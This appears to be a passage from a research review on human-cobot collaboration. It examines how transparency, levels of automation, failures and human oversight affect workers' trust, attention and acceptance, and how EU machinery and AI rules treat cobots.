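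Several experiments show that information helps people who work with robots. Two experiments also tested whether it helps more when the robot is more automated, and their results conflict.

### Three kinds of information

Transparency covers what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next, a reading of the term that Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, describe as one of the most common. At the gearbox station, a screen could show any of these messages:

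- What: "Fetching the second shaft."
- Why: "The camera shows the first shaft in place."
- What next: "Moving to your left in two seconds."

Workers can often see what the arm is doing without a screen, but when it stands still, they may not know whether it is waiting, calculating or broken. A message giving the reason for the robot's decision lets them check that decision. For example, if the first shaft is still lying on the bench, they can tell from the message that the camera has made a mistake. Knowing the robot's next move matters most to workers whose hands are in the way.

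People's answers to questionnaires also separate these kinds of information. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, began with 64 statements about how understandable a robot is. Over three stages with 1,223 participants, they reduced these to 26, in three groups that roughly match what, why and what next. The groups were correlated, so people who find a robot's reasons clear also tend to find it predictable. An experimenter who adds only explanations should therefore check whether people also feel better able to predict the robot.

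Experiments on "transparency" give workers different kinds of information. Some explain the cobot's reasons, some add status messages, and others use lights, sounds or projections. A benefit from one may not carry over to another, since knowing why the cobot chose a shaft, for example, won't help a worker move out of its way.

### What a test of the claim has to compare

Suppose people rate their willingness to work with a cobot from 1 to 7. Without a display, they give the less automated version a 5 and the more automated version a 3. Adding a display raises both scores by one point, to 6 and 4, so people still prefer the less automated version by two points. For transparency to make up for the effect of automation, it would have to raise the more automated version's score by more, for instance from 3 to 5.5, while raising the other only from 5 to 5.5.

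Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. To find one, researchers have to vary automation and transparency in the same experiment, which gives at least four combinations. Researchers who only added a display to a highly automated cobot would see a benefit in both of the cases above and couldn't tell them apart. Fallahi and colleagues cite a result of this kind, in which people trusted autonomous robots more when the robots explained their decisions.

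There is good reason to expect that telling workers what the robot is doing helps more when the robot is more automated. Alonso and de la Puente point out that people who do almost everything themselves know how the work is going, whereas a robot that runs without them is harder to observe and predict. A worker might learn a lot from a message that the arm is fetching the second shaft if the cobot chose that shaft, but learns nothing from it after pressing "fetch the second shaft".

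But information is also more useful to people who can act on it. At the gearbox station's second setting, the worker has to approve each step, so knowing the reason for it helps them decide. At the third setting, the arm goes ahead anyway, and the worker may have no use for the reason until something goes wrong. If this is right, people would value explanations most at a middle level of automation.

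A combined test of automation and transparency needs a cobot that does the same work with and without telling workers what it is doing. Comparing the upper levels of the ten-level scale can't separate the two effects, because transparency already falls as the level rises.

### Explanations and blame

After observing a delivery robot in a hospital, Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, tested how people assigned credit and blame. They varied both how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour.

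People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less of each to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot less. These explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

This last result is the interaction the claim predicts. One possible explanation is that a robot acting on its own does more things that people can't explain, and when they can't explain something, they suspect a colleague. If a cobot stops halfway through a gearbox, for example, the worker may assume that someone on the previous shift changed a setting. A message that the gripper has lost air pressure would show that the colleague wasn't to blame.

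However, blame differs from acceptance. A worker might know exactly why the cobot stopped and hold nobody responsible, but still want to control it with the button again. The experiment also tested only explanations, so it provides little evidence about displaying the robot's next move.

People may have been responding to how independent the robot seemed as much as to what it did. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* notes that the robot in Kim and Hinds's experiment received more credit and blame even when its autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. Describing a robot as autonomous can have a similar effect. According to an NC State news release on a study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, people usually blamed the robot for an error if they had been told that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it. *Who is responsible?*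 (2025) describes what appears to be the same finding more modestly, reporting that the autonomous robot received almost as much blame as the human. Autonomy doesn't always attract blame, however, as the same paper also cites research in which people held partners *more* responsible when those partners seemed to have less agency.

Merely hearing that a robot is autonomous seems to affect trust less. Fallahi and colleagues had 33 people visit a house where Pepper, a humanlike robot, asked them to help with tasks such as feeding a cat. They told some participants that the robot was acting independently and others that a person was controlling it. A person controlled it every time. Participants who were told the robot was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 compared with 5.16), but not significantly more reliable, capable or ethical, and both groups were about equally likely to do what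 it suggested. The difference in sincerity is doubtful because it was the only significant result among four trust ratings (p = 0.038). The group told about a human controller also saw that person check the robot before every task, so what participants were told was not the only difference between the groups.

### Laying a table with a robot

The other combined test, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, is in the same Gutman thesis as the cube experiment. Fourteen healthy older adults, aged about 70 on average, worked with a robot arm to lay a table in a laboratory.

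The arm put a plate, a cup, a fork and a knife in preset places. At the high level of automation, it brought the items by itself, and the participant could only start and stop it. At the low level, it asked on a screen which item to bring and waited for an answer. Seven people worked at each level. Everyone laid the table twice, once with messages about what the arm was doing, such as bringing a plate, and once with messages that also gave the reason.

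The researchers concluded that people seemed to prefer less information when the robot was more automated, and more when they were directing it. This is the opposite of what the claim implies. It fits the idea that people want information they can act on, since people working with the highly automated robot had nothing to decide. The researchers explain the result differently, saying that a message on a screen is passive, so even busy people could take it in. This might explain why people who directed the robot could cope with more information, but not why people with less to do wanted less of it.

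The evidence for this preference is thin. The thesis reports significant interactions between automation and information for how long the robot stood idle, how active people were and where they looked, but it gives no preference ratings for the four combinations. The statistical tests also seem to treat 28 sessions as independent, although only 14 people took part, which can make differences between the two groups of seven look more certain than they are.

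The reasons the robot gave were not very informative either. The thesis's example is "I'm bringing the plate since you asked me". People at the low level already knew what they had asked for, and people at the high level had never asked for the plate in particular. A reason that revealed something about the robot's assessment, such as which place setting it had classed as incomplete, would have been a better test. No version announced the robot's next move. Every version included messages, so the experiment can't show whether some information is better than none.

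Reports of the research also differ on which combination worked best. The conference paper reproduced in the thesis links participation to low automation with *less* information. The journal version, *Levels of Automation and Transparency* (2021), adds a task with a mobile robot that follows a person and reports that low automation with *more* information encouraged people to stay active. The next experiment planned in the thesis was to use high automation with less information, because the robot performed better that way and the risk of clutter and confusion was lower.

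People at the low level of automation looked at the robot for longer, which the researchers counted as engagement, but their sessions were also longer. Dividing the average looking time by the average session length gives about 73% at the low level and 86% at the high level, so people may have spent a larger share of their time watching the more automated robot.

The effect on perceived safety is similarly unclear. One test showed a difference among the four combinations (p = 0.042) and another showed no significant effect (p = 0.48), but the researchers did not give averages that would show who felt safest. People at the low level moved closer to the robot, which the researchers took as a sign of comfort, but they also had more to do, which may be why they moved closer.

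Many participants said it bothered them to get all their information from a screen, and suggested a voice. The same researchers tested voice feedback in the table-clearing experiment covered earlier, which varied the form of feedback as well as the level of automation. *Evaluating levels of automation with different feedback modes* (2023) reports that high automation with voice feedback gave the best overall interaction. This suggests that people with a highly automated robot don't necessarily want less information, and may just want to avoid repeatedly turning to a screen. The results can't be compared directly with those of the table-laying experiment, though, because that one varied the amount of information rather than how it was delivered.

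### Information at a fixed level of automation

Other experiments test whether information helps at all, without varying the level of automation. In *Working with Industrial Cobots*, 124 people watched videos of a cobot in an online study. The researchers varied how much information participants received about the cobot and how often it made mistakes.

More information made the cobot seem safer and more intelligent. Fewer mistakes made it seem more intelligent, likeable and trustworthy. According to the study's summary, information had no overall effect on trust, but mistakes damaged trust more when people had less information.

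The smaller drop in trust for the more transparent cobot could be good or bad. If the information helped people understand that a mistake was minor or unlikely to recur, they were right to keep trusting the cobot. But if it made a faulty machine look competent, they may have trusted it too much, since trust is calibrated only if it falls when the robot becomes less reliable. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask people how often they expected the cobot to fail and compare their answers with the actual error rate. The perceived-safety result also calls for caution, because participants watched the cobot on video and were never within reach of its arm.

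In *Analyzing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (2026), 80 participants did assembly tasks with a cobot, taking turns with it in one task and working at the same time as it in the other. The researchers provided visual cues, sounds, or both, and in the simultaneous task they also tried projecting guidance into the workspace. They deliberately introduced errors, including robot failures, communication errors and faulty movements.

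Combined visual and audio cues, and the projections, improved people's understanding of the task, comfort and trust, particularly when they worked at the same time as the cobot. This makes sense, because someone working alongside the arm needs to know where it is going, while someone taking turns can wait for it to finish. Information helped more in the more demanding arrangement, which resembles the claim about automation, but a cobot that works closely with someone doesn't necessarily make more of the decisions, just as one of two people carrying a table could give every instruction. Only the simultaneous task had projections, so the study can't show whether they would have helped less with turn-taking.

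The study's findings on errors are preliminary. Errors reduced trust and perceived safety. Faulty movements caused stronger stress reactions than robot failures, which mainly made the cobot seem less reliable. Combined cues helped people regain trust afterwards. A worker may therefore need different information after different errors, such as whether the arm will move again after it swings the wrong way, or whether it will drop the next part after dropping one.

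### After the cobot makes a mistake

In *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a message can repair trust and autonomy after a cobot fails. The 39 participants were 26 years old on average, and only three worked in production. In a virtual-reality warehouse, participants pulled a lever to make a cobot fetch a package from a shelf, then put the package on a table.

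Each participant did this six times. The cobot succeeded twice and failed four times, in random order. Two failures were mild, with the gripper not picking up the package, and two were severe, with the cobot knocking over a nearby shelf. In only one failure of each kind, a screen beside the cobot showed a message about the failure and the next steps. After every failure, the participant had to climb some stairs to fetch the package.

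| What happened | Trust in the cobot (1 to 6) | Worker autonomy (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 4.04 | 4.34 |
| Mild failure, no message | 2.79 | 3.51 |
| Mild failure, message | 2.93 | 3.71 |
| Severe failure, no message | 2.35 | 3.34 |
| Severe failure, message | 2.76 | 3.64 |

Failures reduced trust and people's sense of autonomy, and the message significantly improved both, but it restored only a small part of the loss. After the severe failure, trust was 1.69 points lower than without a failure, and the message recovered 0.41 points, or about a quarter of the drop. After the mild failure, it recovered about a tenth. The message seemed to help trust more after the severe failure than after the mild one, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

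It isn't clear that designers should try to restore more trust than this. The cobot failed in two-thirds of the tasks, so low trust was reasonable, and a message on a screen did not fix the gripper. But a cobot that reports its own failures is more useful than one that doesn't, because workers can at least rely on its reports. A general trust score doesn't distinguish between trusting the cobot to do the job and trusting it to show when it can't, so researchers could ask about each separately.

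Participants also reported more autonomy when they received the message, which is more surprising because it gave them no new options. They had to use the stairs either way. Glawe and colleagues suggest that telling workers the reason for the failure and the next steps supports them. This fits self-determination theory, in which people can feel autonomous while following instructions. A manager could exploit this by giving workers explanations in place of choices. This would have limits, though, because even with a message, participants felt clearly less autonomous than when the cobot worked.

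The severity of the cobot's failure had no significant effect on autonomy, perhaps because people had to make the same climb after either failure. Glawe and colleagues did not check whether participants read the message carefully, so the message could have a larger effect on people who do. The shelf was also virtual and could not hurt anyone, and a real collision might damage trust too much for a written message to repair.

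### When more information gets in the way

Angelopoulos and colleagues say that transparency can overload people with information and lead them to trust a robot too much. It can also distract them, since a worker who is reading a screen isn't looking at the arm. At the low level of automation in the table-laying experiment, people looked at the screen for about 15% of the average session. Looking away is harmless when a robot is laying a table, but riskier when it is moving a part such as a gearbox housing towards someone's hands.

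A sound or a projection onto the bench lets people keep their eyes on the work. Sound works less well in a noisy factory, especially with several cobots side by side, and a voice that announces every routine step would probably irritate workers within a day. These experiments were too short to test that. Workers who find a message reassuring on the first gearbox may be ignoring it by the hundredth, and they might then also ignore a message that reports a fault.

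The content of a robot's messages matters as well as the amount. *Should robots display what they hear?* describes research in which people felt more comfortable with a medical robot and trusted it more when it announced its current and upcoming actions, such as coming closer. Later work on the same robot, however, suggested that revealing its real capabilities and inner workings might make the interaction worse. Patients can get ready if they hear that the robot is about to approach, but they may not know what to do with the knowledge of how little it understands, even though that might be exactly what they need to avoid relying on it too much.

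Information about a person can also feel like an instruction, as it seemed to when the delivery robot displayed the path it expected people to take. At the gearbox station, projecting where the arm is going may therefore be better than projecting where the worker's hand should go.

In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small social robot that ran without human help. One version answered only when asked, apart from brief check-ins. The other offered help and encouragement when it detected that someone was struggling or frustrated. People trusted the second version more, provided that they and the robot could understand each other's speech, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not differ reliably between the two versions.

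The extra trust may still have been earned, because the robot may have made the task more pleasant, which is a benefit in itself. The study was also a pilot, some participants dropped out, and assignment to groups was not fully random. And the robot's encouragement isn't transparency in the sense used here. But the result is a reason to be careful about judging a display by trust scores. A cobot with a friendly voice could score well even if its messages contained no information about when it was likely to fail. Alonso and de la Puente describe a model of transparency that includes this information, with predictions of success or failure based on the robot's past performance. Showing workers that the cobot misidentifies one shaft in ten might lower their trust, which would make the display more useful.

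None of these experiments finds the point at which more information stops helping. The table-laying experiment comes closest, but it compared only two amounts. If people prefer the smaller one, the best amount could be smaller still or between the two. An experiment would need at least three amounts to find a turning point, and would have to test all three at two or more levels of automation to show whether that point changes. The online study also calls for finer steps in transparency and reliability, and for a test with a real cobot.

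The gearbox station could provide one. Workers would use both the second and third settings, first with no messages, then with the arm's next move projected onto the bench, and then with the projection and a reason for every step. After a few days with each combination, they would choose which to keep. Their choice would measure acceptance directly, whereas the experiments here mostly measure trust, comfort or blame. Another version could show the reason only when the worker asks for it, which some workers say in interviews they would prefer. The researchers should also plant some errors, because the display that workers like best may not be the one that helps them catch a wrong part.

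## How well people oversee a more automated robot

Workers can like a cobot, feel safe beside it and understand its messages, yet still miss a rare error, such as a bearing it has installed upside down in a gearbox. Most cobot experiments measure feelings, output or effort, so they provide little evidence of how well workers catch such errors. Much of the evidence on oversight comes from fields such as aviation and process control, where researchers have long studied how people supervise automation that seldom fails.

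### How oversight weakens

Suppose the gearbox station runs at its third setting, in which the cobot fetches and places parts without waiting for approval, and it seats one bearing in 500 upside down. In the first week, the worker checks every bearing closely. The bearings are nearly always right, so the checks get shorter, and by the third week the worker sorts screws instead. This is a fairly reasonable response, because the screws always need sorting and checking takes effort but almost never turns up a mistake.

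People who check a human colleague's work behave similarly, and how much they slacken seems to depend on how good the colleague is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which reports experiments on double inspection, summarises earlier research showing that people are more likely to slacken if the colleague performs well. Researchers did not find this effect with a moderately reliable colleague, and a poor one can make people try harder.

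Once the checks become shorter, the worker's situation awareness starts to decline. People who command every move know how the work is going, but at the third setting the worker can find out only by watching. Someone who just looks up from the screws sees a half-built gearbox and a moving arm, which isn't enough to tell how the work is going.

When a faulty bearing arrives, the worker may notice it late or not at all. Hopko and colleagues explain that performance often declines in long, monotonous tasks and in tasks with rare errors, and link this decline to fatigue, workload, situation awareness and trust. A tired worker who has lost track of the assembly has little to go on except the robot's good record, which suggests that the bearing is fine. If the worker notices the fault only after the cover goes on, someone has to take the gearbox apart again. If the robot stops working, a worker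 who hasn't seated a bearing by hand for a year may struggle to take over.

The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is happening and to be able to take over when necessary. Mica Endsley, whose research shaped the modern study of situation awareness, calls this the automation conundrum. People stay ready by doing the work and finding faults in it, and they do less of both when the robot is reliable. If a cobot's error rate is halved, the worker has half as many errors to practise on and may catch a smaller share of them.

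### When automation chooses the action

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested for this trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant either a higher level within one stage or automation of a later stage. The participants in most of the experiments were students.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by how automated they were and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result, Kendall's tau, is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and -1 if it always goes with a lower one. It measures an effect's direction and consistency, but not its size.

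| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | -0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | -0.24 |

More automation tended to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed. But individual experiments disagreed. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

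Onnasch and colleagues call their results fairly conclusive, which seems too strong. They used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had predicted the direction, but it makes significance easier to reach. With two-tailed tests, the p-values would be about 0.06 for taking over and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

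For cobot designers, the most useful result comes from six of the experiments, in which the automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action or choosing it for them. In these, the correlation between level of automation and performance after a breakdown was -0.90, compared with -0.34 overall. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if they need to be able to take over.

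At the gearbox station, this would mean that a camera that reports which parts are in place harms oversight only a little, while software that decides which part comes next harms it much more. Even in the second setting, where the worker taps to approve each step the cobot proposes, the cobot makes part of that decision.

But the figure of -0.90 rests on little evidence. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured how people performed after a breakdown, with correlations of -0.82 and -1. Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both experiments. The boundary is plausible, but a designer would be unwise to treat it as established. The meta-analysis also doesn't support the rule that a middle level is best, because it found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

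These experiments also measured a different problem from the one at the gearbox station. In them, "taking over" meant resuming a task by hand after the automation had broken down completely. A stopped arm is easy to notice, but a cobot that seats a bearing upside down keeps moving, so the worker has to spot the error before taking over.

Li, Wickens and colleagues studied stages of automation in a simulated robot-arm task, under both routine and abnormal conditions. The meta-analysis includes what appears to be an early version of this experiment. Of all the studies in the meta-analysis, it showed the most consistent loss of situation awareness and the clearest improvements in routine performance and workload. However, people controlled the simulated arm and did not work beside it.

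*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) concerns pilots. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which fits the idea that people stay more alert when they keep the final decision. But releasing a weapon is a serious decision, and a worker who approves 400 routine steps in a shift may well start approving them without checking.

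### Objections to predicting oversight from the level of automation

Some researchers doubt that a level of automation can predict how people will perform. David Kaber, whose experiments are in the meta-analysis, has raised concerns about inconsistency among the individual results. Jamieson and Skraaning go further, arguing that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that researchers cannot deduce from experiments on levels of automation. They would rather study such systems directly and draw design principles from them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

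Jamieson and Skraaning's objection seems weaker for a single cobot on a bench than for a power station's control room, because the gearbox task is short and repetitive and only a few things can go wrong. Still, a model that needs adjusting for each system can't predict how many faults a factory's workers will miss. Research on cars has similar problems. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies report that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on, and others disagree.

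### Inspecting parts after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested more directly how well people notice faults. The researchers had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

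Some participants inspected the boards alone. The others believed that a robot arm had checked each board first, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Their job was to catch anything it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had planned the marks in advance and the arm inspected nothing, although participants watched it appear to photograph some boards and could hear it moving behind a partition. The marks showed all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session but left out five of the 24 in the last quarter.

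People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. They missed about 15% of the defects without the robot and 34% with it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched. Both sped up from about 19 seconds an image at the start to about 11 at the end, and both uncovered around 90% of each board. They also gave similar ratings for how hard they had worked and how responsible they felt.

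Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving the square over the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with an automated assistance system, people opened the information that would have exposed an error, missed the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. If this explanation is right, oversight can weaken without the visible slackening described at the gearbox station, and a supervisor who checks that the worker looks at every bearing would see nothing wrong.

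The evidence is only suggestive, because it depends on five defects and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from another one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot. Their output did not differ across the three conditions, though they tended to report the least effort when working with the robot.

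People may also have missed the defects because they had become rare. By the last quarter, the people following the robot had seen 240 boards with no defects left for them to find, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. People tend to miss things that turn up rarely, whether or not anyone else is checking. In a factory, rarity and reliance on the robot occur together, because a good robot leaves few faults for people to find, but the remedies differ. If rarity is the problem, a manager could plant a faulty part now and then. If people are relying on the robot, it might help more to hide its result until they have finished their own check, although this gives up much of the time the robot could save.

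People and the robot together still caught more defects than people working alone, even though people had become worse at catching the robot's mistakes. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and people found 3.3 more, for a total of about 22 if they left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole session, or roughly 19 in every 24, which is about three fewer. If people working with the robot had stayed as attentive as those working alone, the team would have caught about one more defect.

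The experiment compared working with a robot to working without one, so it can't show how oversight changes from one level of automation to the next. The arm also didn't share a workspace with anyone. There is even less evidence from people who work with real cobots. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* tested the situation awareness of 15 cobot operators and found that a third had trouble sensing key elements of the situation, although all of them correctly answered more than half of the questions about understanding it. This matches the idea that people can know a job well and still miss what is in front of them. However, the results don't show whether these operators would have noticed more when working by hand.

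### When a better robot makes up for weaker oversight

Whether more automation leads to more bad gearboxes depends on two things, how often the robot makes a fault and what share of its faults the worker catches:

missed faults = parts × fault rate × (1 − share caught)

The figures in this table are invented. Each row assumes 1,000 parts.

| Situation | Fault rate | Share caught | Missed faults |
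|---|---|---|---|
| Less automated cobot, attentive worker | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| More automated cobot, less attentive worker | 2% | 70% | 6 |
| The same worker with a more accurate cobot | 0.67% | 70% | 2 |
| The worker pays even less attention because faults are rarer | 0.67% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Nobody checks a very accurate cobot | 0.2% | 0% | 2 |

If the share of faults that the worker catches drops from 90% to 70%, the share missed triples, from 10% to 30%. To break even, the more automated cobot has to cut its fault rate to a third, from 2% to about 0.67%. With the shares caught in the circuit-board experiment (85% and 66%), the fault rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.9%.

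The fourth row shows Endsley's conundrum. Making the robot more accurate can reduce the share of faults that people catch, so the break-even point moves as engineers approach it. In the last row, however, the cobot makes only two faults in 1,000 parts, so no more than two can get through even if the worker never looks. A sufficiently accurate robot can therefore do without human oversight for routine quality.

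That doesn't hold for a fault that could injure someone, because the formula gives a scratched housing and a dropped one the same weight. It also leaves out timing, so an upside-down bearing counts as caught even if the worker finds it after closing the gearbox, which is too late for the purposes of oversight.

Factories will also struggle to measure the share of faults that workers catch, since their records contain only the faults that somebody found. If workers report half as many faults this month, the cobot may have improved or the workers may have stopped looking. Planting faulty parts, as an experimenter would, could show which has happened and give workers practice at spotting faults.

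### What the rules require

Safety rules set some minimum conditions for how much control a cobot must leave to workers, whatever the workers prefer. The most important rules in Europe are the international robot safety standard ISO 10218, the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight. The table shows these rules as they stood in early December 2026.

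| Rule | Does it cover cobots? | What it requires for oversight | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Yes, as a voluntary standard | Protection from injury by the robot, including ways to stop it | Companies can use it now |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Stop controls on all cobots, and the means to correct those that learn | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not directly, for AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery | People can understand, override and stop high-risk AI | Equivalent machinery rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

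ISO 10218 aims to prevent injuries, and its 2025 edition includes the separation-distance rule covered earlier. The standard isn't designed to make sure that a worker notices a badly fitted part.

The Machinery Regulation is broader and applies from 20 January 2027. Some older guides say 14 January, but a correction changed the date, as IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies. The Regulation requires manufacturers to fit a stop control at each workstation and, in most cases, an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The emergency stop must back up other protection and can't replace it. This makes sense given the evidence on attention, because a worker has to notice that something is wrong before a stop button can help.

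Manufacturers also have to keep operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress as low as possible. They must take into account principles that include avoiding a work rate set by the machine and "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A cobot that runs on a timer is hard to reconcile with the first principle, even if some workers like it, as is a highly automated cobot with the second if it leaves a person to watch all day for one fault in 500. Neither design is banned outright, but a manufacturer would have to show that it had reduced the strain as far as it could.

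Further duties apply to machines whose behaviour changes as they learn and that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. People must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it safe, and it must stay within its defined task and space. Where relevant, it must also communicate what it will do and why, in terms operators can understand. These duties do not apply to a cobot that follows a fixed program, however much of the task it does alone.

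Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Article was due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. The Machinery Regulation alone will now set the requirements for such AI, as KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from a German occupational safety body, explains. The European Commission must add health and safety rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14.

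How much protection workers get will depend on what the Commission writes, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023 1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* points out. In the meantime, manufacturers may follow standards developed for the AI Act. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

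Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, because standards can't create rights that the law doesn't guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, gives no warning and keeps no record that would let the driver find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring, from January, that safety software in machines that learn can record data about its safety decisions, and that the data is kept for a year. But the record is only for manufacturers to prove to national authorities that they followed the rules, so the driver might never see it.

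Article 14 could still apply directly to some software used with cobots. The AI Act separately lists certain uses of AI in employment as high-risk, including allocating tasks based on people's individual behaviour or traits. A system that gave the slower worker the simpler gearboxes might qualify. The rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027.

The new law also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or quality control doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. At the gearbox station, software that detects a worker's hand and stops the arm would count as a safety component. Software that checks for an upside-down bearing probably would not, unless a badly fitted bearing could hurt someone. If it doesn't count, the employer would have to decide how carefully people check its work.

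## Surveys and video studies of attitudes to autonomous robots

In many studies of autonomous robots, participants watch a video or read a description instead of seeing a robot in person, then answer questions. Researchers can survey hundreds or even thousands of people this way, including workers who have never used a cobot and might soon have to decide whether they want to. But participants have to imagine the robot they are asked about, and different people may imagine very different machines.

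### Robots that can ignore commands

The best-known of these studies, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), found that autonomy makes robots seem threatening. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots doing various tasks. One group saw robots presented as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, while the other saw robots presented as able only to follow them. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, a 2023 review, reports a sample of 176 people recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk.

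People who saw the autonomous robots considered robots in general more of a threat to jobs, resources and safety ("realistic" threats) and to human identity and distinctiveness ("identity" threats). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. All these differences were statistically significant, but significant differences can be small, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

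Both kinds of threat helped explain the more negative attitudes, and realistic threats often explained more. This suggests that employers should worry more about whether workers expect to lose their jobs or be injured than about whether a cobot makes them feel less special. However, the researchers varied only the video, so people who disliked the robots for some other reason may also have rated them as more threatening.

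The video also combined autonomy with disobedience, which is a larger problem for applying its results to cobots. On the ten-level scale, only a level 10 robot disregards the person. Even at the gearbox station's third setting, the cobot stops when the worker presses the stop button. People may have objected mainly to robots that nobody can overrule. That would fit Zafari's model, in which perceived control changes how people react to a robot's agency. To test this, researchers would need a third video, showing a robot that acts on its own but always stops when ordered.

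The questions also went beyond factory work. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) reports that the negative attitudes included unease or nervousness about social and emotional interactions with robots. Such interactions hardly arise with a robot arm that holds gearbox housings.

A robot's appearance may also affect acceptance. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, describes a study in which 369 people watched videos of café robots. The robots looked mechanical, humanoid or almost human, and either did limited tasks under supervision or worked fully autonomously. People were least willing to use the most humanlike robot, especially when it was highly autonomous. Most cobots look like machines, so people may mind autonomy less in cobots than studies of humanlike robots suggest.

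Feeling threatened doesn't always make people less accepting, either. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), a video led people to believe that robots either could or could not have conscious minds. Those who believed in robot minds saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness, yet they expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots. This result counts against the threat model's assumption that more threat means less acceptance, although the experiment varied beliefs about robot minds, not how much of a task the robots did.

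### Mixed feelings about the same robot

A single scale from "dislike" to "like" can't show ambivalence, which means having both strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing. In an invented example, three workers list their thoughts about a cobot and then rate it from 1 (dislike) to 7 (like).

| Worker | Positive thoughts | Negative thoughts | Like-dislike rating | Ambivalence score |
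|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Torn | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Keen | 5 | 1 | 6 | -1 |

Workers with no strong feelings about a cobot and workers with strong feelings for and against it both choose 4, the middle of the scale. If a more automated cobot moved workers from the first group to the second, the average rating would stay the same, and a researcher would conclude that automation made no difference.

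The last column uses a standard formula for ambivalence, where P is the number of positive thoughts and N the number of negative ones:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part of the formula rises with the number of thoughts, and the second part subtracts any imbalance between them. One weakness of the formula is that it gives a passing doubt the same weight as a serious fear.

In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) tested whether autonomy raises both positive and negative evaluations, as the appraisal account predicts. They gave 163 German students a picture and description of VIVA, a child-sized home robot that was still a concept, and a short scene in which someone comes home and wants to relax. In the low-autonomy version, the person says the robot's name and tells it to play music. In the high-autonomy version, the robot notices the person's nod, greets them and suggests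 a playlist, and the person agrees.

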